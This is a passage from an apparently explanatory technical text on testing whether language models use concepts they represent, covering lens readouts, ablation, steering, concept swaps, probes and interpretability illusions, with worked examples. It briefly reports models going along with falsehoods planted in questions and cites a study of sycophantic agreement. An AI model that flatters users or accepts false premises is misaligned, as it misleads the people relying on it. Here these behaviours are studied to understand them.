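Pass@10 is 3 out of 3 with the right labels and 0 out of 6 with the wrong ones. If "spider" had ranked second in all three rows, the first row alone would have looked just as good, but we could have seen from the "spider" column that the word ranked high regardless of the question. The number of questions limits how strong this evidence can be. Three labels can be matched to three questions in six ways, so the correct matching would score best by chance one time in six. With five questions there are 120 possible matchings, and with larger sets a computer can try a few thousand at random and count how many score at least as well as the correct one.

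Exchanging labels can't show why "spider" ranks better on its own question, because the better rank could be a by-product of reading "webs". A matched prompt, such as "The number of letters in the word 'webs' is", helps check for this. If "spider" ranks equally well on that prompt, its rank on the original question is no evidence that the model identified the animal in order to count its legs.

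## Testing by intervention whether the model uses the concept

Suppose "spider" ranks near the top on the spider question but far down the list on matched prompts. The concept is decodable, and something about the question put it there, but the model may still reach "8" without using it. To test this, researchers replace the concept's representation with another concept's partway through the calculation, let the remaining layers run as usual, and look at the answer. If the model uses the concept, the answer should change to match the new one.

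### Ablation, steering and the swap

Researchers usually make the change along the concept's lens vector. Steering adds a multiple of this vector $v$ to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. Ablation removes whatever part of the state lies along the vector. If $v$ has length 1, this means

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

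A swap exchanges the strengths of two concepts. The lens vectors for the original concept and its replacement form the two columns of a matrix $V$, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the swap as

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

The pseudoinverse of $V$, written $V^{\dagger}$, gives the two coordinates in $c$, which are the amounts of the two vectors that together best approximate the state. $\sigma$ exchanges these coordinates, and the rest of the state stays the same.

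For example, let the vector for "spider" be $(1, 0, 0)$ and the vector for "ant" be $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Both have length 1, and they overlap, as the vectors for two small animals might. The state $(4.6, 0.8, 2)$ contains 4 units of "spider", 1 unit of "ant" and a remainder:

$$(4.6,\ 0.8,\ 2) = 4\,(1, 0, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2).$$

Exchanging the 4 and the 1 gives

$$1\,(1, 0, 0) + 4\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (3.4,\ 3.2,\ 2).$$

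The table compares the three interventions on this state. Each score is the inner product of the state with the word's vector.

| Intervention | New state | "spider" score | "ant" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4.6, 0.8, 2) | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Ablate "spider" | (0, 0.8, 2) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Add 3 units of "ant" | (6.4, 3.2, 2) | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Swap | (3.4, 3.2, 2) | 3.4 | 4.6 |

Because the vectors for "spider" and "ant" overlap, ablating "spider" also removes most of the score for "ant", and steering towards "ant" also raises the score for "spider". The swap exchanges the two scores exactly.

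The swap also makes a more specific prediction. Replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the answer from "8" to "6", and general damage to the model would rarely produce that answer. If the model stops answering "8" after an ablation, it may have needed the concept, or the ablation may have damaged something else. Steering shows what a concept can do when someone adds it, which may differ from what it was doing before.

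All three methods depend on the accuracy of the lens vector. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda expects errors in the vector to matter more for interventions than for reading. An ablation removes only the part of the concept that the vector captures. An experimenter can compensate by pushing the concept below zero, but this also increases the unintended change caused by the vector's error. If an intervention has no effect, the model may not use the concept, or the vector may have missed the part it uses.

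### Interventions on two-step questions in 2024

The swap had several precedents. In *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to suppress the hidden step in two-step questions. One question asks for the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia. The hidden step is association football, and the answer is England.

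They read the hidden state at the last token, one layer at a time, and used the logit lens to score every token in the vocabulary. They lowered the scores of the hidden step's tokens to the lowest score in the vocabulary and left the other scores unchanged. They then solved for the hidden state that came closest to producing the new scores, put it back into the model, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. As a control, they repeated this with an equal number of random tokens.

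In both models tested, Llama-2-7B and OpenAlpaca-3B, suppressing the hidden step from about layer 15 to layer 20 made the right answer less likely. Suppressing random tokens had almost no effect at any layer.

The intervention only partly suppresses a token, because Llama-2-7B has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so in general no state has exactly the requested scores. For a single token, the closest state achieves on average only about 13 per cent of the requested change (4,096 divided by 32,000). Fully removing the concept would therefore probably have a larger effect than the one measured. However, a random control token usually starts closer to the lowest score than the hidden step does, so suppressing it changes the state less, and part of the difference between the groups could come from the size of the change.

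Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, repeated the experiment on another model, GPT-J, and found the effect at layers 17 to 19. Again, random tokens had no clear effect. On one-step questions, such as "The capital of Spain is", suppressing the subject at the last token made little difference. This makes sense if the model has already looked up facts about Spain at the word "Spain".

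Researchers can alter a model's weights so that it gives Hartford as the capital of Spain, but the edited model still answers Madrid when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens because the model retrieves the capital in early layers when the question names Spain, but in deeper layers when it must first infer that the country is Spain. Existing methods had edited only the early layers.

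Li and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts. Sometimes the model gave the hidden step as its answer. For example, Llama-2-7B answered "France" when asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship. To find where such failures arise, the researchers ran the model on only the second half of the question, which names the hidden step. They then copied the output of one attention or MLP block at a time from that run into the run on the full question. Copying from the attention blocks at layers 18 and 19 helped most, and both layers are in the range where suppression had worked.

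They then edited the weights of one such attention block so that its output on the full question matched its earlier output on the second half alone. The share of questions on which the model gave the right answer a higher probability than its original wrong answer rose from 59.5 to 87.5 per cent in Llama-2-7B and from 58 to 95.3 per cent in OpenAlpaca-3B. On paraphrased questions, the share rose from 35.7 to 52.9 per cent in Llama-2-7B and from 42.7 to 70.5 per cent in OpenAlpaca-3B.

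One example suggests that the edit repaired the hidden step rather than just inserting an answer. The edit used a question about the country of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective. The model had answered "France", but Dupin's creator was the American writer Edgar Allan Poe. After the edit, the model also changed its answer to a question about the city where Dupin's creator died, from Paris to Baltimore. Baltimore is correct, and it appeared nowhere in the edit.

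### Moving later states back to earlier layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied when the hidden step becomes available. They built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the hidden step is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each of six Llama and Pythia models, they discarded questions that the model still answered correctly when the song or the word "performer" was removed. They then compared a few hundred questions that each model got right with a few hundred that it got wrong even though it answered each step correctly on its own.

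To find Lennon, they used Patchscopes to have each model put its own hidden states into words. With states taken from "Imagine" or its counterpart in other questions, the model named Lennon or his counterpart on 41 to 78 per cent of questions, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, this intermediate answer first appeared at layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly. The final answer first appeared at the last word of the prompt, at layer 16 on average.

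This order suggested that the model may fail when it identifies Lennon too late, because the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. To test this, Biran and colleagues saved the hidden state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the saved state at an earlier layer in the same position. This back-patching gives the model a second pass through some of its layers. It corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

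These percentages are generous because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and when the right answer is already a close second, almost any disturbance might move it into first place. A fair baseline would use disturbances of the same size with no information from later layers. The pattern of successes is more persuasive than the totals because, in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, successful patches at the last word mostly moved upper-layer states into lower layers, as the explanation predicts.

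The hidden step appeared later on failed questions in four of the six models, by three layers in Llama 3 8B, but slightly earlier in the other two. Back-patching shows that timing can matter, but it moves the whole hidden state, including anything else the model has computed about the question. Only an intervention on the concept of Lennon itself can show that the model uses it to reach Ono.

### Swapping the hidden step in Claude

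Gurnee and colleagues made that kind of intervention with the Jacobian lens. On the spider question, they swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, so that attention could not retrieve the original concept from elsewhere in the prompt. Claude's answer changed from "8" to "6". This single example is weaker evidence than it looks, because 6 is a common number of legs and might be the model's second most likely answer even without the swap.

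The swap in the rhyming poem is stronger evidence that the model uses the concept. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the planned rhyme "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The model had changed "coming" to "morning" to suit a rhyme it had not yet written. Similarly, in the game with past choices between A and B, swapping the vectors for repeating and switching reversed the model's choice in both directions.

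A systematic test used 50 two-step questions and replaced each hidden step with a random alternative from the same category. A swap succeeded only if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top choice.

| Model | Successful swaps | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 40–67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 56–81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 56–81% |

The intervals are calculated from the 50 questions. The gap between Haiku and the larger models could be due to chance, but all three rates are far above what random damage could produce. The failures are harder to interpret, since the model may have answered those questions in another way or the lens vectors may have been inaccurate.

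A broader ablation supports the result. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest band, Sonnet's accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Its predictions on ordinary text changed much less in most places, so the ablation had not simply broken the model.

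They repeated the interventions with the other two lenses. On two-step questions, ablating the Jacobian lens's vector for the hidden step changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as ablating the logit lens's or tuned lens's vector. Swaps with the Jacobian lens also succeeded substantially more often in all three Claude models.

The Jacobian lens has some of this advantage because its vectors are calculated from effects on the output. The ablation measure also counts any change in the output, whether or not it makes sense. The swap results are better evidence because a swap succeeds only if it produces one particular answer. They also supplement the comparison of readouts, where the Jacobian lens had only a modest lead over the logit lens on two-step questions. A rough direction may be accurate enough to find "spider" but not to replace it, which would fit Nanda's point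 about errors.

### One vector, many questions

If a model has a general representation of France, the same swap should work whatever someone asks about France. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's representation of France with that of China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's instead. Unlike the spider question, these prompts name the concept, so the experiment tests how widely the model uses a representation, not whether it worked out a hidden step.

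The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. Swapping each of four examples in a category for each of the others gave 192 trials, and the swap produced the expected answer in 76. It succeeded in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. The other 34 successes came from months and animals, more of them from months.

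Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101. In the worked example, this would change "spider" from 4 to −2 and "ant" from 1 to 7, values the model may never produce on its own. However, the expected answer had often moved up the list at normal strength without reaching the top, so at least some of these trials probably needed only a stronger change in the same direction.

The success of a swap depended strongly on how well the concept was represented beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues measured this by how closely the hidden state pointed along the concept's lens vector. Countries had the highest values and number words the lowest. The swap formula partly explains why initial strength matters, since swapping coordinates of 4 and 1 changes each by 3, while swapping 0.2 and 0.1 changes each by only 0.1.

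The failure on number words therefore doesn't show that the model ignores those numbers. It may handle small numbers outside the directions the lens covers, or represent them in directions that don't match the lens vectors for the words. Before taking a failed swap as evidence that a model doesn't use a concept, an experimenter should check that there was enough of the concept to swap. Even then, the result applies only to the task tested, because a concept that is easy to read can affect one task but not another.

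### Whether the vector already contains the answer

The main objection to these swaps is that the vector for "ant" might already contain part of the vector for "6", because insects and the number six often appear together. Swapping in "ant" would then insert the answer directly, and the model would not need to work out how many legs an ant has.

Nanda describes a more elaborate version, in which the direction for "Paris" may be roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. Given a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could work out separately that the answer is a capital and that champagne is French, then add the two directions. Replacing "France" with "China" would then give Beijing, even though the model never used the country to look up the capital. The experiment with many questions can't rule this out, because each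 question could supply its own second direction, such as one for "language" or "continent".

To test the objection, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the hidden step with swaps of the answer, applying both over different ranges of layers. If swapping "spider" for "ant" worked only by inserting "6", it should take effect at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6". In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the swap of the hidden step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percentage points of the model's depth, or about a sixth of its layers.

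Nanda finds this convincing. In the layers between the hidden step and the answer, swapping the hidden step was much more effective than swapping the answer. If a shared "Frenchness" direction explained the effect, the two swaps should have been about equally effective.

The comparison doesn't rule out the objection, though, because a swap can only exchange what is already in the state. Before the model has worked out the answer, "8" and "6" may both be close to zero, so swapping them would change almost nothing. If "spider" is already strong at that point, swapping it for "ant" would insert whatever share of "6" the "ant" vector contains. The answer swap could therefore start working later than the "spider" swap even if the objection were correct. A better control would add the same amount of "6" to the state at the same layer and check whether that alone changes the answer.

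Arithmetic provides stronger evidence. On the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues swapped several of the concepts that the lens had found in Sonnet 4.5:

| Swap | Calculation it implies | Model's new top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

The vector for 63 led to the answer 70 when it replaced the vector for 42, and to 133 when it replaced the vector for 21. The later layers must have applied the remaining steps of the calculation to whatever number they received, because a vector that only contained an answer would have pushed the model towards the same answer both times.

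Swapping 4 or 17, by contrast, had essentially no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition without using those lens directions. Swapping the final 7 made the implied answer more likely but not the top choice. These results come from one sum on one model, but they address the objection more directly than any of the factual questions.

### The replication on Qwen

Nanda's team repeated the interventions on Qwen 3.6 27B and measured how much each swap raised the probability of the new correct answer. The readout and the swap both replicated on the multilingual questions. The results on the typo set also replicated, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, possibly because the team made mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker.

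Two-step questions at first seemed to show a weak but real effect, but when the team compared this with the effect of swapping the answer directly, the direct swap always worked better. Nanda thinks this happened because the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. So the objection may be right about Qwen on those questions.

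That explanation is plausible, but testing it would require two-step questions that Qwen can still answer and whose hidden steps are less closely related to their answers. For now, the evidence that models use hidden steps in factual recall is much stronger for Claude than for Qwen. Arithmetic was also among the failures, which is unfortunate because the Claude results on arithmetic are the best answer to the objection.

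### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also produce the expected answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers copy part of a hidden state from one prompt to another. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the states on two prompts and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched state is

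$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

This replaces the part of $h_B$ along $v$ with the corresponding part of $h_A$ and leaves the rest unchanged.

Their toy network takes a number $x$, stores it as $(x, 0, x)$, and calculates its output by multiplying these three values by 0, 2 and 1 and adding the results. The output therefore equals $x$ and comes entirely from the third value. The first value changes with $x$ but doesn't affect the output. The second value is a dormant pathway, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

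Now take the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two values and leaves out the third. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along this direction gives

$$(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).$$

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the network had received 5. An experimenter would conclude that this direction carries $x$, but the third value actually carries it, and that value is still 1. The patch read $x$ from a value that has no effect on the output and wrote it into one that normally does nothing.

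Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John hands some milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They used distributed alignment search, which looks for the direction that, when patched, best changes the output as intended. It found a direction inside an MLP block that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the block contributed very little to the task. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common inside MLP blocks, where many directions have no effect on the block's output. They think patching the residual stream, as lens swaps do, is less prone to the problem.

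In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended distributed alignment search, which members of their group had developed. They objected to Makelov and colleagues' test for an illusion, which removes the part of a direction that has no effect on the next step and patches along what remains. If most of the patch's effect disappears, the direction counts as illusory.

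Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third value in the toy network, the one that really carries $x$. Its direction is $(0, 0, 1)$, and removing the ignored part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along that remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, whereas patching along the full direction raises it to 5. The test would therefore reject the correct direction.

However, the example depends on the length of the remainder. If we first rescale it to length 1, the patch gives 5 and the correct direction passes. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but here it makes it smaller. Rescaling doesn't fix the test either, because the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ would then pass too. The toy network is too simple to show whether the test can distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one.

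Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. Patches inside the MLP blocks changed the model's answer to the expected name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6 per cent of the original sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much the difference between the two names' scores changed. Wu and colleagues regard the low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure, which seems fair. But the toy example still shows that a patch can give the right output for the wrong reason.

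The risk is smaller for lens swaps, because nobody searched for a vector that would turn "8" into "6". But a lens vector could still include a dormant direction. *How to track your tangent space* found that much of the Jacobian lens's power comes from directions in which the model's own states hardly vary.

A useful check is to build the vector from the model's own states. The experimenter averages the hidden states over many prompts with one value of the hidden step, does the same for another value, and subtracts one average from the other. This difference can't contain a dormant direction, because the model's states don't vary along one. In the toy network, the difference between the states for 5 and 1 is $(4, 0, 4)$, whose second value is zero.

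Gurnee and colleagues did this for the same sum on Claude Opus 4.5, adding the difference at one layer at a time. Changing 21 to another number altered the answer at around layer 71, changing 42 did so at around layer 79, and changing 49 did so only in the last few layers. The Jacobian lens had found the three numbers at these same depths, so a dormant pathway is an unlikely explanation for that result. Repeating the check on the factual questions would show whether the same is true of the swap from "spider" to "ant".

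## Concepts that can be read but are not used

If a swap leaves the answer unchanged even though the original concept ranked near the top of the readout, it is hard to tell whether the model does not use the concept or the swap failed to replace it. Researchers who train probes, which are classifiers that detect one property of a hidden state, faced the same problem years before the Jacobian lens existed, and most of their arguments also apply to the lens.

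### The arguments about probes

An accurate probe for nouns suggests that the model represents which words are nouns, but the probe may have learned this during its own training. If a hidden state only identifies the word "table", a probe with enough training examples can memorize that "table" is a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can learn on its own by giving each word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have encoded labels that the researchers made up afterwards, so any success must come from the probe's own learning. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels. In ELMo, a language model from 2018, probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but substantially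 more selective on the second. Which layer appears to represent parts of speech better therefore depends on the measure used.

A selective probe can still find information the model doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense never varied. Tense could not help with the task, yet probes could recover it from the models' hidden states. Much of this information came from the word vectors the models started with.

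In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, uses the properties that probes can read from its representations. They trained a linear probe to read a property, removed the direction the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until linear probes could no longer find the property. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much BERT's word predictions worsened when that property was removed.

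*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small transformers trained on nested brackets. A probe's estimates of nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth on ordinary sequences, but removing the directions the probe used did not reduce accuracy on harder sequences. Blocking attention to the most recent unclosed bracket did reduce accuracy. That bracket determines which closing bracket can come next, so the networks seem to have solved the task by looking it up rather than by using the depth.

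### Which objections apply to a ranking of words

Hewitt and Liang's objection mostly does not apply to the logit lens and the standard Jacobian lens, because neither learns from examples of hidden steps. It applies in part to the J++-lens, which does learn from such examples, and to any method that passes ranks to a trained classifier. Experimenters can still favour a result through their choice of layer, position or word. Control concepts guard against this, much as random labels do for probes.

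"Spider" can rank first because "webs" is in the prompt, even if the model does not use the concept to answer. Verb tense can likewise be readable because the word vectors contain it.

This objection also applies to the Jacobian lens, even though the lens is built from causal effects. Those effects are on how likely the model is to say "spider", and they don't show whether its answer about the number of legs depends on the same direction.

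The philosopher Jacqueline Harding sets a stricter standard in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). For part of a model to represent a property, it must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. The last criterion distinguishes a representation from a mere trace such as a footprint, which carries information about an animal but which we wouldn't usually call mistaken.

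A high rank for "spider" meets only the information criterion. Ablation can provide evidence of use, but it removes the concept from the state without putting a false one in its place. A successful swap also shows that a false concept leads to a matching wrong answer. When the state is changed to indicate an ant on a question about a spider, the model gives the number of legs an ant has.

### The language of a Spanish passage

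The clearest case of a readable but unused concept comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a short passage in Spanish that never named its language, followed by one of several requests. "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens's readout at similar rates whatever the request. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the request:

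| Request | Original output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

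Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first four kinds of request on essentially every trial, but had little effect on answers to the last two.

This is much better evidence than an isolated failed swap, which a poor vector might explain. The successful requests show that the vector is accurate enough and the swap strong enough to redirect the model. A poor vector therefore can't easily explain why the same swap makes the model say "Bonjour" and still continue in Spanish.

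The model must use information about the language in some form to write Spanish. The experiment shows only that the continuation doesn't depend on the "Spanish" concept at the tokens of the request. The swap didn't change the passage itself, so the model could have identified the language directly from the Spanish words. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the difference to mean that routine processing can bypass these concepts but flexible reasoning needs them.

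The result on the inserted sentence is weaker because a swap exchanges two concepts. If the state at the request contained both "Spanish", for the passage, and "French", for the inserted sentence, the swap would have kept both and reversed their strengths. The passage would still seem to contain two languages, so "Yes" would still be the right answer. Replacing both concepts with "French" would be a better test.

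Whether a network uses a concept can also change during a single calculation. One of the looped transformers in *Beyond the Training Horizon* follows each relation in a chain once, then moves on to the next. Just before the network used a relation, the researchers replaced that relation's hidden state with its state from two loops later, and the network skipped the relation. At a step beyond the lengths seen in training, accuracy fell to 9.4 per cent. Adding back one direction, the average difference between the earlier and later states, restored it to 93.8 per cent. The same direction worked for different relations, so it could not have supplied the identity of the skipped one. The network still held that information but did not act on it without the added direction.

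### Right answers behind wrong ones

When a model gives a wrong answer while the right one is readable inside it, this suggests that it failed to use what it had. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, looked for such cases in Minerva-7B, a model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. They planted falsehoods in questions, for example asking how many people live in "London, capital of France". Their 125 prompts combined 25 facts with five ways of presenting the falsehood, and the model went along with it in 29 of them.

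In 25 of these 29 cases, the Jacobian lens ranked the true word, such as "Paris", in the top ten in at least one of layers 19 to 29 of the model's 32. The logit lens did so in 21. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.125). It also depends on the threshold, because the four words that made the top ten only with the Jacobian lens ranked 8th or 9th there and 17th to 21st with the logit lens, so a top-25 threshold would have included them for both.

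The study doesn't report how often a "true" word ranks well in the lenses' output when there is no suppressed knowledge. "Paris" might rank well after any mention of the capital of France, whether or not the model has detected the error. Comparing its rank with those of other capitals on the same prompts would help test this.

Davide and Collovà then removed the lens vector for the false word, such as "London", from layers 19 to 29. This corrected 11 of the 25 answers and made 3 worse, while removing a random direction corrected none. The model could evidently produce the correct answer once the false word was weakened. But it may have worked out "Paris" again from "capital of France", so the result doesn't show that the answer came from the "Paris" found with the lens. Removing the vectors for both words at once would test whether it did.

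They also trained a linear probe on 640 prompts about other facts to tell true premises from false ones. It reached 77 per cent accuracy at layer 10, but removing the probe's direction corrected none of the 25 answers. They conclude that the probe found a real representation that does not causally control what the model says.

That conclusion goes too far. The experiment removed the direction from layers 19 to 29, where a probe's accuracy is only about 61 per cent, and not from layer 10, where the probe is most accurate. The predicted effect also seems to have the wrong sign. If the model used a signal that a premise was false, removing that signal should make it accept more falsehoods, but it had already accepted the falsehood in all 25 test prompts. A better test would remove the direction around layer 10 on the 96 prompts where the model resisted the falsehood, and check whether it then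 accepts it.

Models that answer questions about images make similar errors. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two such models about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. When a model called a red traffic light green, for example, they tested whether "red" was still present in its hidden states. They applied the logit lens at the object's image positions and compared the rank of "red" with the ranks of other colours. A small trained classifier combined the results from all layers. The image came before the question, so the question's wording could not affect the hidden states at those positions.

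By this measure, the necessary information was present in 84.4 per cent of the errors made by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0 per cent of those made by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Because the classifier can be wrong, lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 per cent were also calculated, using altered images in which the object was harder to see. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the classifier finds no evidence in 16 per cent of errors, and that this rises to 70 per cent when the object is blurred. If it finds no evidence at least 70 per cent of the time when the evidence is truly absent, then at most 16/70 of the errors, or 23 per cent, can lack the evidence, and at least 77 per cent must contain it. The bound relies on the assumption that a blurred object is a fair stand-in for missing information.

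These figures measure what the models encode. The main reason to think the models didn't use that information is that they answered wrongly, but this could also happen if a model used the right colour and gave more weight to something else. An intervention does support the interpretation that the information went unused, since increasing the models' attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the classifier had found the evidence as when it had not.

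### Directions that seem to do nothing

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, report a direction that a probe can read almost perfectly but that the model apparently does not use. They asked models to explain something either to a PhD researcher or to a five-year-old, and trained probes for "audience expertise" to tell the two requests apart. In Qwen3-30B, the probe was 99 per cent accurate. They then steered the model along the probe's direction and scored how technical its replies were. Steering towards the researcher instead of the child changed the score by −0.04, whereas changing the written request changed it by 1.82.

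The test used 16 school arithmetic problems, which leave little room for technical vocabulary, so the direction had little chance to matter. Steering lowered the score both ways, from 0.12 to −0.12 towards the child and to −0.15 towards the researcher. Comparing the two only with each other hides that drop. In the largest Qwen model tested, with 235 billion parameters, the difference between the two was −0.50, a noticeable effect but the opposite of the one expected. When Li, Bai and colleagues added all six of the directions they studied at once, that model's score on other questions rose by 0.85. The data support the claim that steering had no clear effect in the 30-billion-parameter model better than they support a general claim that models encode the audience without using it.

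Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both images and text. They subtracted the average vector for images from the average for text to get a direction, then removed that direction while the models worked on text alone. In Chameleon-7B, removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on a task about following directions by 27.6 percentage points but raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. Removing it at layer 20 changed accuracy on the directions task by only 0.8 points, so someone who tested only that layer would have concluded that the model didn't use the direction.

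BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images, gave a different result. A probe could read spatial information from the corresponding direction for image interpretation with 73 per cent accuracy, but removing that direction did not selectively harm spatial tasks. Removing larger sets of directions harmed other tasks at least as much as spatial ones.

### Why an intervention can miss

The same study shows that such results can come from a badly estimated direction. In Chameleon-30B, the larger version, the researchers first calculated the image-text direction from the model's vocabulary vectors or from artificial sequences, and removing it had no effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strength. When they recalculated it from real photographs processed in the normal way, removing it from the middle layers lowered accuracy on the directions task from 57.6 to 24.0 per cent.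 Accuracy on logical expressions barely changed, from 55.6 to 55.2 per cent.

The new direction had a cosine of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 with the artificial one, which is enough to make the first ablation ineffective. Suppose the model uses a direction $v$, and the state contains an amount $s$ of it. If the experimenter removes a direction whose cosine with $v$ is $c$, the amount left along $v$ is

$$s\,(1 - c^2).$$

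If an estimated vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the concept's true direction, removing it leaves three quarters of the signal. This is a numerical example of Nanda's point that errors in a vector matter more for interventions than for reading.

Gurnee and colleagues found that a small part of a concept's vector can affect the model's answer more than the rest does. For two-step questions, they built a vector for each hidden concept by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied it. They then split each vector into a part that 25 lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61 per cent of 90 questions, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the concept's lens coordinates at their original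 values, so most of its effect came through the lens directions.

A second copy of the concept can also hide its use. Suppose a model stores "spider" in two places and can count the legs from either:

| Removed | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| Copy A | 8 |
| Copy B | 8 |
| Both | Wrong |

If a model stores two copies of a concept and can use either one to answer, each copy looks unused when tested alone. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the related point that finding one mechanism that produces a behaviour doesn't show that it is the only one. Intervening at every token position deals with copies at other positions, and repeated removal, as in *Amnesic Probing*, deals with copies along other linear directions. Neither method deals with a copy stored in a form the researcher's method can't detect. Later layers may also rebuild a concept after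 an ablation, so it is safer to remove it from every layer in the range being tested.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a model's hidden states distinguished agreeing with a user to please them from agreeing because the user was right. But adding a single vector to the residual stream could not target one without the other. The paper limits its conclusion to this kind of intervention, because other work suggests that intervening on individual attention heads may allow finer control.

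### What would support "not used"

The claim that a model does not use a concept is best supported when the same intervention works on another task, as it does with the Spanish passage. If no such task is available, the experimenter can at least check that the intervention removes what it should. Davide and Collovà did this for their lens vectors on 116 prompts where Minerva already stated the truth. After they removed the true word's vector, only 17 answers still stated the truth, compared with 113 after they removed a random direction. They did not report a similar check for the probe's direction. Removing that direction changed only 3 of 25 outputs, but the ablation may have been too weak to show whether the model uses it.

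An intervention can also change the output by stopping the model from giving a valid answer. *Decodability is not Causality* (2026) interprets an intervention only if the model still answers "True" or "False" as instructed. Some of Chameleon-30B's drop to 24 per cent on the directions task may come from invalid replies, because the task has yes-or-no answers and guessing would score far higher.

The experiment also has to be large enough to detect an effect worth caring about. If an intervention succeeds in none of $n$ independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its true success rate is

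$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

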